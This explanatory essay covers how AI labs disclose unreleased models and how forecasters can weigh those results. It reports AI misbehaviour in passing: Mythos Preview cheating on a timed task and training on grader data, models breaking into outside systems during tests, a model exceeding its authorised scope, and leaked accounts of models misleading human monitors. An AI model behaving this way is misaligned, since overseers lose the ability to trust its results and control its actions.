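# What AI Labs Disclose About Unreleased Models, and How Forecasters Can Judge It

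## Unreleased models, capability tests and forecast questions

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They use and test their models before the public can, often for months, and publish some of what they find in announcements, research posts and system cards. A system card is a document published with a model that reports its capability and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, a periodic account of the risks its models pose, which has covered unreleased models since August 2026.

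Forecasters often try to predict when AI will reach a capability milestone, such as a certain score on a certain test. When a lab reports that score for a model nobody outside the company can use, forecasters have to decide whether the milestone has been reached and, if it hasn't, how much to change their predicted date.

### From training run to release

A lab builds a large model in a long training run, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. During the run the lab saves copies, called checkpoints, and it can load and test any of them like a finished model. A published score may therefore come from a checkpoint that later training changed, usually for the better but sometimes for the worse on particular tasks.

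Lab staff begin using a model, including for ordinary work, well before customers do. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company while the lab tests and refines them. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites their own report that it made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic also published detailed benchmark results for the model before releasing it.

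Around this point, a lab may let outsiders test the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both tested Mythos Preview early. Such testers receive a pre-release model, a version tested before an intended release. The released version may differ because the lab can continue training the model or add safeguards in the meantime. Published data may not fully separate the two versions. For example, Epoch AI's table of models lists separately the pre-release and released versions of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of April 2026, but gives them a single overall score.

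The lab then chooses between a full release, in which anyone can download the model or use it through a website or paid programming interface, and a limited release, in which only approved customers can use it. Anthropic did both on 9 November 2026, putting Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and offering Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI likewise restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

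An internal-only model is one that a lab uses or tests itself and has not released, whether or not it plans to. A model three weeks from launch is therefore both internal-only and "pre-release". Some models stay internal-only for much longer. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just come out, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya noted that the public would not get it for months. They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen, since a lab whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell it to rivals.

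Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. That definition suits their subject, the risks of internal use. Forecasting depends on whether outsiders can test the model, so "internal-only" keeps its narrower sense here.

A model's release lag is the time between its first internal use and its public availability. Labs seldom publish the date of first internal use, so outsiders can usually see only part of the lag. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, Epoch AI gives a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The lag was at least those 117 days, because OpenAI must have had the model running before announcing it.

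### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The tasks might be fixing bugs in real software, solving mathematics problems or answering questions from a professional exam. A score depends on both the model and the test conditions, several of which the tester has to choose.

A model's test results depend partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test: the tools it can use, the prompts it receives, its memory, its retries and its limits on time or money. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will fix more bugs than if it answers once from memory. METR ran most models in a single harness but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

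Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as trying different prompts, improving the harness, and choosing how long the model may reason before it answers. The reasoning setting alone can produce several results for one model. Epoch AI's table lists at least five configurations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from no extended reasoning to the maximum. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If a lab puts more effort into elicitation for its new model than for the older one it is compared with, the gap between them looks larger than it is.

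Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so testers repeat each task. METR ran each task about eight times. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a number is correct, but people usually have to judge open-ended work. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did far better on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

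Finally, scores vary by chance, which testers express as error bars. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a model gets one attempt at each. If the model's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so its score would usually fall between about 72% and 88%. A model whose true rate is 76% would still score 80% or more about one time in five. More tasks and more runs narrow the range, but they don't correct for a harness that favours one model or for a model that was trained on the answers.

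### Time horizon, ECI and AECI

Three measures recur in debates about unreleased models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a set of software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

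p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes, and the model may need much less time or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because the model must succeed more often. The 2025 paper estimated o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

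That warning points to saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that these capabilities in public models are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Even within the old range of task lengths, equal proportional increases in time horizon don't reflect equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,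 though both are tenfold increases. This finding mostly affects the early part of the trend, since leading models left that range some time ago.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% where C equals D. On a benchmark of difficulty 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% if the slope is 0.08 and 72% if it is 0.21. Epoch AI estimates these quantities together from published scores and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It reports a 90% credible interval, the range that contains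 the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on 11 November 2026, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch AI's estimate, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points represent roughly four months of progress.

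AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it also covers the company's unreleased models. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. According to two pages of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview evaluations, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method allows for missing results, so Anthropic can place a new model on the scale without running every test on it. But few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, and treating an AECI of 170 as an ECI of 170 would be a mistake, possibly a large one.

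### How a forecast question resolves

A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and a definite answer. Forecasters give a probability. After the deadline, or earlier if the event occurs, whoever runs the question decides yes or no using its resolution criteria, the rules for what evidence settles it. Those criteria determine whether a result from an unreleased model counts.

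Suppose a forecast question is whether an AI will score at least 80% on benchmark X by 31 December. On 10 December a lab announces a score of 83% for a model it has not released. It releases the model in February, and in March an independent tester runs the public version and gets 81%. If the criteria accept any lab's claim, the question resolves yes on 10 December. If they require an independent test of a publicly available model, it resolves no on 31 December, because the March result comes too late. If the tester had instead got 78% with a simpler harness, the question would still have resolved yes under the criteria that accept a lab's claim.

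The right forecast depends on which rule settles the question. Under the lab-claim rule, a lab has to reach the score and publish it. Under the public-test rule, the lab must also release the model in time, and a tester must run it and publish before the deadline, with the score holding up in the tester's harness. Someone fairly sure that a model of this ability will exist by December can reasonably put the public-test version well below 50%. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. If a lab claims the score but no public test confirms it by the deadline, a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 under the lab-claim rule and 0.49 under the public-test rule.

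OpenAI announced o3 eleven days before the end of 2024 and released it the following April, so any score it reported in December could settle a 2024 question only if the criteria accepted results from unreleased models. Limited releases make the criteria harder to word. A question writer has to say whether "publicly available" covers Mythos 5.2, which is open to verified organisations but not to most people. The writer also has to say which harnesses are acceptable, who counts as an independent evaluator, and whether the test date or the publication date applies.

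### What outsiders cannot rerun

Under strict criteria, forecasters don't have to rely on a lab's word, but they must wait for information that may already exist. Accepting the lab's word leaves them open to selective reporting, in which a lab chooses which results to publish based on how they came out. A lab that tests a model on ten benchmarks and announces only the best three can mislead readers even if every number is accurate.

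Independent testing can partly correct for selective reporting on released models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers' own scores might be cherry-picked. To counter this, Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are favorable. These checks require access to the model, so nobody outside the lab can repeat a test on an internal-only model, try another harness, or run the benchmarks that the lab left out. Sometimes outsiders lack the test as well. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 on an internal benchmark, a comparison that only Anthropic can check.

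Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models, so omissions are hard to spot. Sceptics of fast progress also depend on what labs choose to release. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than time horizons suggest. It largely leaves out Anthropic because Anthropic has not released data of similar detail. Outside review helps only partly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

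## What labs have published about models they have not released

Anthropic has published more about its unreleased models than any other lab, though it blacked out most of the evidence in METR's autumn review. OpenAI has mostly issued warnings about models it was close to releasing. Much of the other public information has come from employees talking to reporters. These disclosures are far more useful to forecasters when they name the model, date it and describe the tests.

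### A system card for a withheld model

The fullest record is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, the company's first for a model it did not put on general sale. A small group of organisations that maintain important software got access, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic held the model back because it could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model.

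According to the card, an early version also went into internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the date on the card. Labs usually keep such dates private. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage company systems before letting staff use it widely. The benchmark scores come from the final checkpoint, so dating them to 24 February would place them too early by an unknown amount. Anthropic's description of the training process gives no dates for the run.

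Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and with models from OpenAI and Google. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 93.9 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder, larger fixes) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
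| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 56.8 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |

Most of the Mythos Preview figures are averages over five runs at the maximum reasoning setting. The figures for competing models come from their developers' system cards or from public leaderboards.

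The size of the advance depends on the benchmark and the model used for comparison. On the Olympiad, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 55 points and GPT-5.4 by two. GPT-5.4 had already passed 95%, so a forecaster asking when any AI would do so learned nothing from the new result. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview led every rival by at least 20 points, which is the best evidence in the table that the withheld model was ahead of everyone else's.

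The summary table in the card has no error bars, but readers can estimate some of the noise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model scoring about 94% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. A lead of 0.2 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to distinguish from that noise. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview's 13-point lead is much larger than the standard error of about 1.1 points.

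Anthropic described the conditions of several tests in enough detail to show how much they affect the results. On Terminal-Bench, it ran each of the 89 tasks five times with a fixed token budget and the standard time limits. It called the comparison with GPT-5.4 inexact because OpenAI had used a specialised harness for its published score. Anthropic then ran a corrected version of the tasks with a four-hour limit. Mythos Preview's score rose to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own Codex harness, scored 75.3%. Mythos Preview led by about 17 points in this set-up, compared with 7 in the first.

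Three AI models graded each Olympiad proof, and Anthropic kept the lowest grade. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, including Mythos Preview itself. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. As a check, Anthropic graded Opus 4.6 the same way and got 42.3%, while the independent site MathArena had measured 47.0%. Anthropic's procedure may be slightly harsher than MathArena's, at least on the older model.

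Anthropic also said that it left out MMMU-Pro, a test built on images from textbooks and exams, because it had found many of those images in the training data and couldn't work out how much they had raised the model's score. Labs seldom say which results they have dropped, let alone why.

Other results come from tests that only Anthropic can run. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview achieved an average 52-fold speedup, against 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 17-fold for Opus 4.5. Anthropic equates a speedup of more than fourfold with four to eight hours of skilled human work. In some runs, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the heavy computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs it had flagged, and people checked the runs with the highest scores, but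 readers have to trust that this caught all the cheating.

The suite had a bigger problem. Anthropic designed it to show that a model was still short of dangerous research ability, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human threshold on every task. Anthropic therefore relied on more subjective evidence. It asked 18 staff whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could, and four more gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, roughly the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, but it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

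Anthropic tested whether progress was speeding up by fitting two straight lines to the AECI scores of its best models over time, one before a chosen break and one after, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With three different breaks, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest comes from a break at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models, released two months apart, to define the later line. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. On the AECI, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026), but outside estimates put it on trend on the public ECI. The card shows that AECI scores rose faster than before, but it has too few data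 points to establish by how much.

Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the main advances came without much help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would help competitors.

Besides METR and Epoch AI, outside testers whom the card does not name evaluated Mythos Preview. One group gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to find. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. Judging by a simpler version of the task, an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and test those four insights. The testers had an early checkpoint and little time, so the result is a lower bound. However, the problem suited AI because progress was easy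 to check. In a separate cybersecurity test, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulation of industrial control systems.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the released model does not advance the frontier beyond the withheld Mythos Preview. A forecaster can use that conclusion to cap estimates of Opus 4.8's scores on public tests, at least where Anthropic's own tests measure the same skills.

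### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

A system card covers one model at launch, so a model that never launches may never get one. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's activities as a whole. The first, the February 2026 *Risk Report*, included internally run models in its scope but focused on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as its most capable model at the time. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview the same month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR stressed that its review did not cover Mythos Preview.

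The next edition, 186 pages long, was the first to discuss in detail models with no planned release. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It describes two internal models, codenamed Model 1 and Model 2.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reviews Anthropic's risk report in detail. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for internal work but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

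Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for agentic work (tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps) and for generating training data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Risk Report states that Anthropic had no current plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that the model was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests without intending to ship. Mowshowitz suggested that it might instead be too specialised for customers, or that Anthropic feared helping competitors. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. If Model 2 was a routine experiment, it would help little in predicting when customers will get similar abilities, but if Anthropic held it back for safety, they could get them as soon as the safeguards are ready.

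The two published measures of Model 2 differ on how far ahead it is. On the AECI it led by only 1.5 points, a gap Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the AECI understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic never gave it the broad range of skills that a commercial product needs.

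That is plausible, but the research test results are also a reason for caution. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than the older Mythos Preview. Either it was worse at this kind of work, or scores on the test vary by several points between models of similar ability. If scores vary that much, some of Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview could be noise. Mowshowitz quotes the three scores without error bars or numbers of runs, which would help settle the question.

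The report was also out of date by the time it appeared. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Those dates come from METR's review. Anthropic had not published them, and METR understood that the codenames differ from those Anthropic uses internally. If the numbering matches the Risk Report's, as seems likely, Model 3 was already finished or nearly so when readers first heard of Model 2. The February report went out of date just as quickly. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so for much of the year the latest one is likely to describe a model that is no longer the company's best.

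Anthropic again concluded that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which it now described as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident than before because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. Mowshowitz criticised the choice of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, not to request an external review of the report.

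Unreleased models also appear in accident reports. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and SiliconANGLE reported that one of the three was unreleased. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find such cases. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic for details, and a follow-up letter from his office complained that the company had not fully answered which models, period and types of test those runs covered. Without that information, readers can't calculate an incident rate for any particular model. An accident shows that a model could do something at least once, but it can be reported only if somebody notices it.

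### OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main pre-release disclosure of 2026 came on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is above High in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Axios described the company as slowing the model's release.

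In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra on 1 September as its first model at the Critical level. The company began a rollout to selected customers two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

"Cannot rule out" is hard to turn into a probability. A lab would say it about a model that was clearly over the line but only half tested, and also about a model some way below the line whose abilities its tests could no longer measure. As a precaution, OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI did later judge Astra to be Critical, but a forecaster cannot tell from one confirmed warning how often such warnings will prove right.

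The warning is strong evidence about whether OpenAI will classify a model as Critical by the end of the year, because the answer depends on the company's own statement. A warning in August should have moved that forecast a long way. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI will complete a particular attack in an independent test. The warning included a name, a date and a threshold, but Axios' one-line account of it contains no score, and a threshold covers many skills at once.

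### AI's share of the labs' own research

Both companies also publish figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. These figures are indirect evidence about unreleased models, because staff do some of that research with models that customers can't use.

Anthropic's earliest measures were of code output. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of that year as they once had. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. The paper's chart marks when internal access to Mythos Preview began and when the model was released, so readers can see that the gain in staff output began before outsiders could use the model.

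In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". Its post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. By August staff were relying on Model 2 for much of their coding, so the index presumably includes work by at least one unreleased model. The public can't check the ratings or split the figure by model. The increase is more reliable than either percentage if Anthropic rated both months the same way. If it used a newer model in August that gives higher ratings to the same work, the increase is overstated too.

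In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, handles well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

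Neither measure tracks how fast the models themselves are improving. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, despite the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported, because research still needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and each contribution turned out to be smaller than first described or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

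By November the reported figures had grown. METR, a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express's summary, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

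METR also had AECI scores for the unreleased models, which showed Anthropic's frontier rising at 1.9 times its rate before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card of a released Haiku model, was about 1.7. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought that adding the unreleased models was decisive, because the public models alone left open the possibility that progress had jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate, and the unreleased models rule that out. The confidence intervals of the two estimates would probably overlap, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 matters less than the newer models continuing the faster trend.

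METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, which brought Anthropic close to its own threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the review as showing that the company had already crossed it. In April Anthropic specified that only the acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed in METR's central estimate, it would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate, well short of a doubling. If AI accounts for nearly all of the extra speed and the true speedup is in the upper half of METR's interval, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold.

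Anthropic redacted evidence that might have settled the point. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against the threshold.

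### Leaks and unnamed employees

Some news about unreleased models reaches the public without the lab's approval. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report is useful to forecasters mainly on timing, because it gave anyone expecting an October launch reason to move the date back. It contains little about how capable the model was.

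The broadest leak came on 24 November, when Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that employees had warned some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026) says the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which staff found it difficult or at times impossible to keep control. Business Today added that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and that Axios credited some of them with mathematical proofs.

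Neither company denied the account in the replies that IBTimes UK quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today reported that Anthropic also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen its security. That delay affects when the model's successors could appear.

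The account is unlikely to be invented, since it draws on two dozen sources at two companies. But they aren't a representative sample, because alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter. "Far more capable" also doesn't specify how large the gap is. By Anthropic's own figures, Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead in August, but Models 3 and 4 followed in the next two months, so the leak and the figures could both be accurate. The leak is better evidence that a gap exists and worries insiders than of how wide it is. The accounts in IBTimes UK and Business Today give no model name, test score or date for the claims about hidden reasoning, so nobody could use them to resolve a forecast question.

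### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No system card, risk report or research-automation index for an unreleased model has come to light from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Meta came closest to a disclosure in September 2026, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta published no test results with his remark.

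These companies may have unreleased models even when they say nothing about them, since Gemini models too spend months inside Google before release. Outsiders have to guess. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one outsider's estimate that AI speeds up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI and substantially less at Google DeepMind. That ranking matches how much the three companies publish, and a lab that discloses little will tend to look slow whether or not it is.

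The table sets the five labs side by side as of late November 2026.

| Lab | What it has published on unreleased models | Model identity and dates | Detail on tests | Release plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Mythos Preview; Risk Report on Models 1 and 2; share of its research that Claude leads | Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026; Models 1 and 2 by codename, as of 15 July | Mythos Preview: harness, runs, some error bars, rivals' scores. Model 2: a few scores beside those of Mythos models | Mythos Preview for selected partners; none for Model 2 |
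| OpenAI | Warning about GPT-6 Astra; claim of a "research intern" | Astra named 27 days before its rollout began | A verdict against a threshold; its own measurements for the intern | Astra released from 3 September; GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly shelved |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's remark on Muse | Muse named | None known | Delayed |
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known | None known | None known |
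| xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known |

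## Three views on how much unreleased results should count

Some forecasters treat a lab's best internal model as the true state of AI and released models as lagging behind it. Others discount any score that outsiders can't check, because the lab that reports it also chose the test. A third group doubts that the labs' private knowledge adds much, since public trends already reflect most of it.

### Starting from the best internal models

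After METR's November review of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in a post, quoted by Mowshowitz, that unreleased models should count. He said the labs have unreleased models that are more powerful than the public ones, and that only a forecaster who counts them can see that progress is speeding up. He also said the labs run their AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users, so they can do far more even with the same model.

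The argument depends on release lag, which means the best public score on any date reflects what the labs could do some months earlier. If the lag were constant, the public trend would have the right slope and a forecaster could simply shift it forward. A growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. If the lag grows by three months over a year, the models released that year cover only nine months of internal progress, and the public trend shows AI moving at three-quarters of its true speed. A model that is never released may not appear in the public record at all, and Anthropic says it does not plan to release Model 2.

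Delaney and Acharya pointed out in August 2025 that a lab has little reason to sell rivals a model that speeds up research, which is also a reason to expect longer delays before release. Google's engineers already had a coding assistant, trained on the company's private data, that outsiders couldn't use. Delaney and Acharya thought some of the most important systems might never reach the public.

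Mowshowitz adds that people who knew the field well had guessed too low. He writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated a speedup of about two times. Mowshowitz also takes the redactions as a hint that the evidence METR could not publish is stronger than the evidence it could. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a projection that nobody could make from public models. He extended Anthropic's internal figures on AI-led research and got Claude leading that research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of the year.

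The surprise over METR's findings is weaker support than it looks. Six weeks earlier, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed the card would have been much less surprised. The doubters had at least a good part of the information but didn't trust it.

### Relying on results that outsiders can check

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, has made the fullest case for scepticism. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that much real work isn't like that. A rising index may therefore measure progress only on tasks that are easy to mark. He looks at records of real work to learn how well AI does on the others.

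OpenAI published such records in September 2026, sorted by how long a person would need for each research task. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), found that the company's agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and he put their 80% time horizon at about 15 minutes. He then applied Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points on the ECI roughly doubles the time horizon. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra should manage 11-hour tasks at 80% success, and GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks, which is 16 times the horizon that OpenAI's records support.

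Naam repeated the exercise in November with newer data. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The index-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

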